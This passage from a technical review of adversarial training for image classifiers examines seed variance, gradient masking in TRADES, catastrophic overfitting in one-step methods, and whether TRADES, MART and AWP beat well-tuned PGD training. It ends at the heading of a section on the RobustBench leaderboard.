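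Tuning helped some methods but not others. Raising the weight of the gradient-alignment penalty from 0.2 to as much as 1.0 never gave more than 8.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST. This counts against gradient alignment as a general remedy, though an even stronger penalty might work. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under the same attack from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10. Similarly, making ELLE's penalty sixteen times stronger gained 3.7 points on PathMNIST but lost 4.4 on CIFAR-10.

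*SORA*'s own method adapts the step size during training. Let $r$ be the slope of the loss after the attack step divided by the slope before it. If the loss follows a parabola along the attack's path, a step of size $\alpha$ should have had size

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

to reach the top. The method replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 16/255. Each colour value then takes a random step between zero and this maximum. With these constants, the maximum shrinks only when the slope after the step is less than about 68% of the slope before it. The program estimates $r$ from gradients of earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes.

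On CIFAR-10, the maximum stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so the adaptation made little difference. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptation cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random choice of step size lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is weak support for the paper's argument that varied perturbations prevent collapse, although the random starts remained and still varied the perturbations.

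The method's inventors chose its settings on PathMNIST, so its results there overstate how well those settings work on other datasets. Changing the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 19.9%. On TissueMNIST, where nobody tuned any method, N-FGSM scored about a point higher than this method under AutoAttack. N-FGSM also led by 2.3 points on TinyImageNet with a WRN-28-10, though its clean accuracy was 6 points lower.

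### Equal epochs or equal compute

The FastAT Benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs, so PGD training with averaging uses almost three times as much computing time as LIET. The table shows how many epochs each method could run on CIFAR-10 if all had the same computing time, assuming time is proportional to epochs.

| Method | Epochs in 43 minutes | Epochs in 117 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, weight averaging | 37 | 100 |
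| GradAlign | 46 | 125 |
| LIET | 100 | 270 |
| N-FGSM | 134 | 362 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 143 | 385 |

LIET reaches 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 43 minutes of training. PGD training can complete only 37 epochs in that time, so to match LIET it could lose no more than 0.5 points from its 100-epoch accuracy. That seems unlikely, since Gowal and colleagues lost 2.6 points by training for 50 epochs instead of 100, although they used a different network and schedule. LIET would therefore probably be more accurate than PGD training after 43 minutes, even though it is less accurate when both train for 100 epochs.

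With 117 minutes of training, the result is harder to predict. PGD training reaches 50.49%, and LIET would have 170 more epochs to gain half a point. But extra epochs can cause robust overfitting, and they give a one-step method more time to collapse. The time might be better used to train a larger network. Pan and Yao did not run either comparison.

A fair comparison of compute should also include the search for settings. *SORA* tried seven combinations of noise and step size for N-FGSM on PathMNIST. Each run took two passes per update, so the seven together took fourteen, compared with eleven for a single run of ten-step PGD. The best of the seven reached 37.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while PGD training reached 54.5% with its standard settings.

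## Random seeds and the size of a meaningful difference

Many reported gains from a new setting or objective are smaller than one point. A gain that small means little unless it exceeds the variation in scores when the method stays the same. Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its score, and testing it on different images or running the attack again can change it too.

### Variation from training, test images and attacks

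The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, their crops and flips, and the starting points of the training attack. Two runs that differ only in the seed end up with different weights and slightly different scores.

Test-set error would exist even if training were perfectly repeatable, because the test images are only a sample of the images that a network might face. If the true robust accuracy is $p$, a test on $n$ images has a standard error of

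$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 50% accuracy, this is 0.5 points for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1.6 points for a subset of 1,000.

Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise because, as with two checkpoints, the standard error depends only on the images on which they disagree. Suppose that under attack, 8% of the images are classified correctly only by network A and 7% only by network B. A then leads by 1 point with a standard error of 0.39, so the lead is probably not an accident of the test set. If the two tests were treated as independent, the standard error would be 0.71 and the same lead would look like noise. The paired calculation needs the result for each image, which a table of accuracies does not contain.

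The attack adds a third source of variation. PGD starts from a random point and Square Attack tries random changes, so a second run on the same weights may succeed on slightly different images. No experiment described here measured this directly, but Gowal and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks with both AutoAttack and their own combined attacks, and at a limit of 8/255 the two scores never differed by more than 0.06 points. Such close agreement would be unlikely if either score had much random error. A short PGD attack without restarts is probably noisier.

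### Measured spread between seeds

The table gives the spread of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only the seed changed.

| Training | Runs | Attack | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, WRN-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 10 | Combined attacks | 50.80 | 0.23 |
| Same, with 500,000 extra images | 10 | Combined attacks | 58.41 | 0.25 |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 (Wu and colleagues) | 5 | 100-step PGD | 52.60 | 0.18 |
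| Same, with self-distilled soft labels | 5 | 100-step PGD | 54.91 | 0.13 |
| PGD training, ResNet-18 (Pan and Yao) | 3 | AutoAttack | 44.33 | 0.08 |
| Same, with weight averaging | 3 | AutoAttack | 50.49 | 0.15 |

Gowal and colleagues report 50.80 ± 0.23 without labelling the second number. It is most likely a standard deviation, because a standard error of 0.23 would imply a standard deviation of 0.73, about three times as large as any other in the table. The other two teams label their figures as standard deviations. Wu and colleagues calculated theirs by dividing by the number of runs. The usual estimate divides by one less, which would raise their 0.18 to 0.20.

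A standard deviation estimated from a few runs is uncertain. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.23 from ten runs is compatible with a true value between 0.16 and 0.42, and a standard deviation of 0.08 from three runs is compatible with a true value between 0.04 and 0.50. All six rows could therefore share a true value near 0.2, and the 0.08 is weak evidence that plain PGD training is unusually repeatable.

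Clean accuracy can vary much more than robust accuracy. Its standard deviation was 1.20 points over Gowal and colleagues' ten runs without extra images, five times that of robust accuracy. In the FastAT Benchmark, the one-step method N-FGSM varied by 2.34 points in clean accuracy and by 0.41 under AutoAttack. Checkpoint selection may be the reason, since the checkpoint is chosen for its robust accuracy, and clean accuracy can differ considerably between the epochs chosen. The variation is not always this large, and Wu and colleagues' clean scores varied by only 0.08 points. Still, if a single run gains a point of clean accuracy at equal robustness, the gain may only come from selecting a different epoch.

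### How far apart two runs can be by chance

Suppose that two methods are equally good and that each has a standard deviation of $s$ between seeds. With $k$ runs per method, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

In 95% of such comparisons, the difference stays within 1.96 standard errors. The last column is for researchers who have to estimate $s$ from the same runs. All values assume a standard deviation of 0.23.

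| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% limit, $s$ known | 95% limit, $s$ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 | – |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Two single runs can therefore differ by 0.64 points even when the change being tested has no real effect. Several results from 2020 are close to this limit or below it. Label smoothing of 0.2 added 0.69 and 0.81 points under AutoAttack on two networks, just above the limit. Warm-up lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points, which is below it. A higher weight decay improved PGD training by 5.8 points, nine times the limit, so a single run per setting was enough to establish that effect.

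One method may be better than another even if the measured difference is below the limit. A team would need about ten runs of each method to detect a real difference of 0.3 points four times out of five. Few teams have enough compute for that on a large Wide ResNet, so gains of this size will often remain uncertain.

Running more seeds does not remove the sampling error that comes from a finite test set. Averaging over a hundred runs would give a very precise estimate of how two methods compare on these 10,000 images, but a few tenths of a point of one method's score could still come from the particular images in the set.

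### Reporting the best run

The highest of several scores is biased upward. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the best of two runs is on average 0.13 points above the mean, the best of three 0.19, the best of five 0.27 and the best of ten 0.35. The same bias arises when a team tries ten values of a hyperparameter that has no effect and reports the best score.

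These amounts look small, but they matter when only one method benefits. If a team reports its own best run of three and trains the baseline once, its method will win three times out of four even if the two are equally good, because each of the four runs is equally likely to be the highest.

Choosing a run by its score on validation images reduces the bias. Gowal and colleagues chose the better of two networks this way for most settings. Scores on their 1,024 validation images have an error of a point or more, much larger than the spread between seeds, so the choice was close to random with respect to the test score. Their TRADES network, chosen this way, beat the ten-run average of PGD training by 1.11 points. Subtracting the full 0.13-point bias from choosing the better of two runs still leaves a lead of 0.98 points, or about four standard errors, so the advantage of TRADES in that setup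 is unlikely to be luck.

Wu and colleagues list their five runs separately.

| Accuracy under 100-step PGD (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 52.80 | 52.28 | 52.74 | 52.55 | 52.63 |
| With soft labels | 55.13 | 54.88 | 54.92 | 54.91 | 54.73 |

Run 1 is the best of the five for both methods, and its clean accuracies match those in the paper's main results, so the main results seem to come from the best run of each method. This could easily be a coincidence, and it hardly affects the comparison between the two methods. Both scores are about 0.2 points above average, so the gain is 2.33 points in run 1 and 2.31 on average. The 0.2 points do matter when someone copies one of these scores into another paper and compares it with an average.

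A seed that scores well may not produce a better network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan of ordinary accuracy. In that study, networks that did better on one set of test images did no better on average on a second set, with a correlation of only 3.1%. Most of the spread between seeds came from which borderline images each network happened to get right. If the same holds for robust accuracy, choosing the best seed on the test set raises the reported score but not accuracy on new images.

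### TRADES runs that look robust only under PGD

The calculations above assume that scores cluster around an average, but Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found settings in which they do not, in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using a beta of 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. The table shows two runs that differ only in the seed.

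| Accuracy (%) | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable run scores 4 points higher under PGD but 10 points lower under AutoAttack. Square Attack breaks far more images than PGD, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under ten-step PGD than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each setting and counted the unstable ones.

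| Unstable runs out of ten | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Beta 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Beta 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also reduced the number of unstable runs from ten to zero at a beta of 3 and a batch size of 128.

The instability seems to come from the TRADES penalty, which a network can reduce by distorting its loss surface so that the training attack gets stuck. Li and colleagues followed one run batch by batch and found spikes in the penalty's gradient, while the gradient of the ordinary classification loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the network classified attacked training images better than clean ones, which also happens in catastrophic overfitting.

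They detect the masking with a measure of how well the attack has converged. If the attack stops at the point $x^k$, the measure is

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle.$$

This measure is the further increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts within the permitted range. It is zero if the attack has reached a maximum and large if the attack stopped where the loss could still increase substantially. In the unstable run, the measure rose sharply at epoch 102, while accuracy under ten-step PGD changed only slightly.

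Checkpoint selection makes the problem worse. Unstable runs averaged 27.63% under ten-step PGD and regular ones 24.40%, so masking adds about 3 points to the score used to choose which weights to keep. Some runs later recover without intervention, but selecting the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy will tend to pick one from the masked period. Choosing among seeds by PGD accuracy also favors unstable runs. With seven unstable runs in ten, a team that trained three networks and kept the best under PGD would keep an unstable one about 97% of the time.

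Under AutoAttack, the unstable runs averaged 12.92% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, and the regular runs averaged 20.09%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The standard deviation of a few regular runs therefore wouldn't show how bad the next run might be. A team that tested one unstable network would overrate TRADES if it used PGD alone, and would conclude that TRADES hardly works if it used AutoAttack.

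Li and colleagues address the instability by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches after any epoch in which the convergence measure exceeds a threshold, and by rejecting checkpoints from such epochs. With the previously unstable seeds, accuracy was then 24.50% under ten-step PGD and 19.99% under AutoAttack, almost the same as in the regular runs. Adversarial weight perturbation did not help.

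The constant learning rate probably makes these failures more common than in ordinary practice. When the rate dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, none of three runs was unstable at a beta of 3, though three runs are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. At a beta of 1, all three were unstable and averaged 28.80% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 4.82% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with a constant rate and batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at a beta of 1 and none at 3 or 6. The usual CIFAR-10 setup, with a beta of 6 and a falling learning rate, is therefore fairly safe. Searching over beta using PGD is riskier, because masking can make the lowest betas look better than they are.

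### Collapsed runs in one-step training

Results from one-step methods can also vary widely between seeds, because catastrophic overfitting may occur with one seed but not another. These are standard deviations over three runs in the FastAT Benchmark on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, weight averaging | 55.05 ± 0.34 | 50.49 ± 0.15 |
| LIET | 56.69 ± 0.18 | 49.99 ± 0.15 |
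| N-FGSM | 53.64 ± 0.25 | 47.77 ± 0.41 |
| FGSM-RS | 49.15 ± 5.09 | 43.09 ± 5.33 |
| ELLE | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 32.46 ± 25.27 |

If two of the three runs scored about the same, Pan and Yao's averages and standard deviations are enough to estimate each run's score. On that assumption, two ELLE runs reached about 47% under AutoAttack and the third about 3%, so the average of 32.46% is far from all three. The failed run would still have scored about 47% under ten-step PGD, the attack used to select checkpoints, so the failure could not have been detected during selection.

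FGSM-RS, the one-step method with a random start, seems to have failed differently. The same calculation gives two runs at about 46% under AutoAttack and one at 37%, with a similar difference under ten-step PGD. This is consistent with one run collapsing early and checkpoint selection choosing weights from before the collapse. FGSM-RS averages 4.7 points below N-FGSM, but the standard error of that difference is 3.1 points. Its successful runs may be less than 2 points below N-FGSM, so one bad seed could account for most of the difference.

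The leading methods vary little enough across seeds that smaller differences can be meaningful. Under AutoAttack, PGD training with weight averaging beats LIET by half a point, or about four standard errors, so the difference is probably real. LIET and NuAT, the two best one-step methods, differ by 0.11 points, which is less than one standard error, so their order could easily change with three new seeds.

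### Certified robustness across seeds

Le and Cao studied how certified robustness varies across seeds. Certified robustness differs from accuracy under attack because it requires a mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation changes a network's prediction for a given input. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. A verification program then had five minutes to find a proof for each of 100 test inputs.

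At a perturbation limit of 0.007, the program certified an average of 54.3% of the MNIST inputs, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds. The same networks' accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. On the frost images, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the limit.

Testing on 100 inputs gives a standard error of about 5 points, which is too small to explain the MNIST result. Le and Cao also split the inputs into two halves and found that the number of proofs in one half correlated with the number in the other at 97% or more on MNIST, so some seeds did produce networks that were much easier to certify. On the frost images, the correlation ranged from 31% to 83%, so chance in the choice of inputs may explain more of the variation.

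These networks were trained in the ordinary way, without attacks or any term that rewards robustness. Many sets of weights can fit MNIST equally well but differ greatly in how far the images lie from the decision boundary, and nothing in ordinary training favours weights that keep them farther away. Adversarial training does, which may be why its scores vary so much less. The program may also fail to find a proof because it ran out of time, even if no adversarial example exists, so some of the spread could reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

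Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The improvements range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and the papers give no confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. The missing intervals are a fair criticism, but we can't use the spread among ordinary networks to estimate how much those results would vary, because methods for certified robustness train networks specifically to make proofs possible. Testing the claim would require retraining the published methods with several seeds each.

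## Whether newer training objectives beat well-tuned PGD training

Rice and colleagues claimed in 2020 that early stopping alone, which means using a checkpoint from before the end of training, gives plain PGD training the same gains as "virtually all" recent algorithmic improvements. These included TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising (which adds filters inside the network) and matrix estimation (which rebuilds each image from a random part of its pixels).

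Their argument depends on three premises:

1. Earlier comparisons used overfitted final weights for PGD training but nearly the best checkpoint for its rival.
2. The networks in the new comparison differ only in the training method.
3. If PGD training matches TRADES, it also matches the other improvements.

The evidence for the first premise is good. PGD training lost about 8 points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint, and the TRADES code stopped training just after the learning rate dropped. The evidence for the other two premises is weaker.

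### Which networks did they compare?

With early stopping, PGD training had a robust error of 42.3% under the twenty-step PGD attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 43.4% that paper had reported for TRADES. Under the slightly stronger attack of Rice and colleagues, the errors were 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES.

They say both sides used a WRN-28-10, but the published TRADES score came from a WRN-34-10, and the PGD-trained network may not have been a WRN-28-10 either. Gowal and colleagues treat the released version of that network as a WRN-34-20, which is consistent with its score of 53.38% under their combined attacks. Their own WRN-34-20 scored 52.91%, while ten WRN-28-10 networks averaged 50.80% with a standard deviation of 0.23.

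If the released network also produced the 42.3% error, the PGD-trained network was twice as wide as its rival. Doubling the width of a WRN-34-10 added 1.7 points for Gowal and colleagues and 1.1 for Pang and colleagues, so width alone could explain a lead of 1.1 to 1.8 points. If the network was a WRN-28-10, PGD training won with a slightly smaller network. The two sides also used different weight decays, so the second premise is false in either case.

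The third premise has little support because Rice and colleagues give matching scores only for TRADES. TRADES had the best published score, but that score depended on its settings, and a method with a lower published score might do better if all methods used the same settings. For logit pairing, Rice and colleagues cite Mosbach and colleagues, who found that much of its apparent robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

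Running a competing method's code isn't always a fair test either. Rice and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES against ℓ2-bounded perturbations. The TRADES code had no settings for this threat model, so they used the attack settings that had worked for PGD training. The best TRADES checkpoint had a robust error of 53.6%, compared with 28.4% for PGD training. They rightly did not present this gap as evidence that PGD training is 25 points better.

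### TRADES under shared settings

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with each objective, using the same weight decay, schedule and checkpoint selection. The table gives accuracy under their combined attacks, which always used a perturbation limit of 8/255. For the second row, they raised the limit during training only.

| Training | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Clean, extra images (%) | Under attack, extra images (%) |
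|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| PGD training, limit of 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| TRADES, cross-entropy attack | 83.01 | 52.76 | 89.12 | 58.98 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

TRADES beat PGD training by 1.11 points without extra images and by 1.04 with them. Gowal and colleagues concluded that Rice and colleagues were wrong and that TRADES is better when both methods use early stopping.

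But TRADES also lost 2.1 to 2.6 points of clean accuracy, so its higher robust accuracy may just reflect a different balance between the two. PGD training has no beta to adjust this balance, but a larger training limit has a similar effect. Without extra images, raising the limit by a fifth brought PGD training within 0.10 points of TRADES in robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was still 0.9 points higher. With extra images, TRADES kept a lead of 0.68 points. Gowal and colleagues mention that TRADES did not benefit in the same way from a larger limit, but they give no scores.

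A fair comparison requires tuning TRADES as well as PGD training. With a cross-entropy training attack, TRADES improved to 52.76% without extra images. The best version of TRADES in the table beats the best version of PGD training by 0.95 points without extra images and 0.68 with them. Two single runs of the same method can differ by 0.64 points by chance, so TRADES probably has a small advantage, but these runs can't establish its size.

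The TRADES loss also did better than the plain loss when both used the same training attack, whether that attack was based on cross-entropy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. This held with and without extra images, and the six differences range from 0.57 to 3.38 points.

### Can weight decay explain the disagreement?

Pang and colleagues listed the weight decays behind the three conflicting results in their slides.

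| Comparison | PGD training | TRADES | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | TRADES |
| Rice and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | PGD training |
| Gowal and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | TRADES |

Pang and colleagues conclude that nobody is wrong, because the result depends on weight decay. TRADES does better when both methods use the same weight decay, and PGD training does better when it alone has the better value. In their own experiments, with both methods at a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES led by 1.64 to 1.87 points under AutoAttack on a WRN-34-10 and by 0.96 to 1.25 on a WRN-34-20, depending on the batch-normalisation mode.

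Weight decay explains which method scored higher, but not the size of the 2019 gap. The published TRADES accuracy of 56.6% under twenty-step PGD was almost 11 points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training. Both training runs used a weight decay of 0.0002, but the older one did not use early stopping. Rice and colleagues were therefore right that most of this gap did not come from the TRADES objective.

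Rice and colleagues compared the methods only under PGD, which also favoured PGD training. In Pang and colleagues' matched runs, TRADES had a smaller lead under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack in all four cases, and in one of them PGD training was ahead by 0.17 points. Rice and colleagues would therefore probably have underestimated TRADES even with equal weight decays.

### MART

MART, which dates from 2020, gives more weight to images that the network is unsure about. If $x'$ is the attacked version of image $x$ and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, its loss is

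$$-\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

The first term of the loss is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. The third penalises changed predictions, as TRADES does, but multiplies the penalty by the total probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the clean image. An image with a 90% probability for the correct class gets a tenth of the full penalty, while one with 30% gets seven tenths.

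Without extra images, MART scored 51.93% and TRADES 51.91%, but MART's clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. With extra images, which made the setup stronger, MART scored 0.16 points less than PGD training, a difference within the noise. MART therefore lost its gain over PGD training in the stronger setup, while TRADES still had one.

Gowal and colleagues also found that MART tends to cause moderate gradient masking, as in the WRN-70-16 that lost more than 10 points under stronger attacks.

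The training attack can also cause masking. Switching PGD training to an attack on the margin raised accuracy under forty-step PGD from 53.87% to 54.72% but lowered accuracy under the combined attacks from 50.80% to 48.79%, so testing only with PGD would have made the change look like an improvement.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is one of the few later methods that other teams have compared with a good PGD baseline. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced it and claimed that it consistently improves existing methods by a notable margin. AWP limits the perturbation of each layer's weights to a fixed fraction of their norm. By default it computes this perturbation in one step, so a training update with a ten-step attack needs about twelve forward-backward passes instead of eleven.

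The paper also suggests that early stopping might not be enough, because it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy partly by leaving the network undertrained. A network stopped near epoch 100 resisted attacks on only about 60% of its training images, roughly 20 percentage points less than at epoch 200. AWP was meant to let training continue without widening the gap.

Later results only partly support this explanation. Stutz and colleagues found that AWP almost removed the decline in test accuracy late in training, but the final network no longer fit its training images closely.

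The improvement in test accuracy is easier to confirm. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models with AWP and with PGD training for 200 epochs, using the same learning rate, schedule and weight decay of 0.0005. The PGD-trained WRN-34-10 averaged 51.84% under AutoAttack, close to the 52.19% of Pang and colleagues, so the baseline was not weak. The table combines these results with those of two other teams.

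| Baseline | Baseline under AutoAttack (%) | With AWP (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, early stopping (Stutz and colleagues) | 45.4 | 46.4 | 1.0 |
| WRN-28-4 (Ye, Zhou and colleagues) | 49.12 | 51.07 | 1.95 |
| WRN-34-10 (Ye, Zhou and colleagues) | 51.84 | 53.51 | 1.67 |
| ResNet-18, weight averaging (Wu, Wang and Chen) | 49.93 | 50.72 | 0.79 |
| WRN-34-10, weight averaging (Wu, Wang and Chen) | 53.97 | 55.01 | 1.04 |

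AWP improved all five baselines. The first result is weak evidence by itself because it used only 1,000 test images. On the WRN-34-10 of Ye, Zhou and colleagues, the standard deviations were 0.33 and 0.39 points, so the gain exceeds four standard errors even if each average comes from only two runs. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point on both of their networks, so AWP did not simply trade clean accuracy for robustness. They also found a gain of 1.36 points on CIFAR-100.

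The gains are smaller when the baseline uses weight averaging. PGD training with averaging but without AWP reached 53.97% on a WRN-34-10, slightly more than AWP without averaging in the other team's experiment. When AWP is added to a baseline without averaging, some of the measured gain may therefore be robustness that averaging would have provided with less computation.

### Other comparisons from 2024 to 2026

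The same rerun gives a less favourable picture of TRADES than the 2020 studies. These are averages over several seeds on a CIFAR-10 WRN-28-4.

| Training | Clean (%) | Twenty-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| TRADES, beta of 3 | 84.94 | 50.23 | 47.51 |
| TRADES, beta of 6 | 84.21 | 52.33 | 49.53 |
| TRADES, beta of 9 | 82.40 | 53.12 | 49.88 |
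| AWP | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 |

On this small network, PGD training beats all three versions of TRADES under twenty-step PGD, but TRADES with a beta of 6 or 9 beats it under AutoAttack. With a beta of 6, TRADES is a modest 0.41 points better under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is also 1.2 points higher.

*ExGrad* proposes a method that builds on AWP. The method computes separate weight gradients for clean images, attacked images, and attacked images with perturbed weights. It tries a small step along each gradient, measures how the margins on attacked images change, and combines the three gradients based on those changes. The combination may subtract the clean gradient, and a radius setting limits how far the coefficients can depart from an equal mix.

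With a radius of 0.8, the method beat AWP under AutoAttack by 0.18 points on the WRN-28-4 and 0.47 on the WRN-34-10. Neither gain is certain, because the first is smaller than the new method's standard deviation of 0.30 points and the second is only slightly larger than AWP's 0.39. The 1.75-point gain on CIFAR-100 is more convincing. With a radius of 1.0, the method beat AWP on the WRN-34-10 by 3.25 points under twenty-step PGD but was 0.86 points worse under AutoAttack. The method appeared in October 2026, so other teams have had little time to repeat these results.

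Several recent papers have removed the weight-decay mismatch of 2020. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) use Pang and colleagues' training recipe, including a weight decay of 0.0005, in their main experiments. Both keep the original penalty weight of 6 for TRADES and MART. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also trains every method with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay. It tunes its own penalty weight on validation images but leaves the baselines' other hyperparameters at their published values.

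These comparisons use the same training settings for each method, but they don't tune each method equally. The TRADES beta of 6 comes from a recipe with a weight decay of 0.0002. At a weight decay of 0.0005, raising beta to 9 increased robust accuracy on the WRN-28-4 by 0.35 points, although it reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points. A new method that tunes its own balance between clean and robust accuracy could therefore gain that much over TRADES without having a better objective.

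Some reported gains are about that small. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) compares its method with PGD training, TRADES, MART and the reweighting method MAIL on a ResNet-18. It reports beating the best baseline by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points under AutoAttack on three datasets. The smallest gain could easily be chance if each score comes from one run. Another team would need to rerun the experiments to confirm the larger two, and this report describes no such rerun for this method or for those in the three papers above.

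### Certified training after retuning

Certified training, a related field, produces networks whose robustness a program can prove. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025; first released in 2024) put the main methods into one codebase with the same architecture, training schedule and verification program, and went beyond matched settings by systematically tuning their hyperparameters.

The standard older method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates the range of values each layer could produce under any permitted perturbation. For example, if two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, and a ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 2. Training then minimises the worst loss that the final ranges allow. These ranges are often much too wide, so newer methods apply IBP to a smaller region or combine it with PGD.

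The table compares IBP with the best of four newer methods in each setting. The published gap uses the scores from the original papers, and the retuned gap uses those from the benchmark.

| Certified accuracy | IBP, published (%) | IBP, retuned (%) | Published gap (points) | Retuned gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit of 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.26 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, limit of 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
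| CIFAR-10, limit of 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, limit of 1/255 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

IBP improved in all five settings. Its gap in certified accuracy to the newer methods almost disappeared at the larger limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but remained about 8 points at the small limits on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At 8/255, where certified accuracy was nearly equal, the best newer method still had higher clean accuracy than IBP (54.28% against 48.51%).

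Retuning also changed the ranking. It raised the TinyImageNet score of CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that calculates tighter ranges for the final layer, from 17.93% to 22.14%. This put CROWN-IBP ahead of two 2023 methods whose published scores had been about 3 points higher than its own.

Mao and colleagues argue that earlier papers systematically under-tuned hyperparameters. Retuning usually improved the newer methods too, so poor tuning was not limited to the baselines. There were also problems in the code, such as implementations that used different batch-normalisation statistics for the clean and robust losses within a single update. These results don't show how much TRADES or AWP would gain from similar treatment, but they do show that a fair comparison can erase one advantage and leave another almost intact.

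### Which version of the claim holds

Some newer methods beat well-tuned PGD training, so the claim that early stopping matches virtually all improvements is too strong. TRADES beats PGD training by 0.4 to 1.9 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack or similarly strong attacks when both use a weight decay of 0.0005 and TRADES has a beta of at least 6. AWP adds about 0.8 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, including about a point on a WRN-34-10 that already uses weight averaging. MART shows no gain with extra images.

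There is good evidence that most of the early lead newer objectives had over PGD training came from early stopping and other settings. It is still unclear how much of TRADES's remaining lead would persist under equal tuning, because a larger training limit nearly eliminated it in one experiment without extra images. The case for AWP is stronger, since three teams found a gain and it reduces clean accuracy only slightly and adds little computation.

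## What a fair comparison of training methods should report

A robust accuracy score can help answer three different questions, and each needs its own experiment. Someone choosing a network to use wants to know which trained model is most robust. A researcher with a new objective may ask whether it beats PGD training when both use the same recipe, or whether it still does when each uses its own best settings.

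| Question | Kept equal | Free to differ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which trained model is most robust? | Test images, perturbation limit, attack | Everything about training | RobustBench (Croce and colleagues) |
| Which method is better under one recipe? | The test, network, data and training settings | The method | FastAT Benchmark (Pan and Yao) |
| Which method is better when each is tuned? | The test, network, data and search effort | The method and its settings | CTBENCH (Mao and colleagues) |

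The dispute over TRADES arose partly because Rice and colleagues compared two trained networks in 2020 and drew a conclusion about training methods.

### What the RobustBench leaderboard ranks

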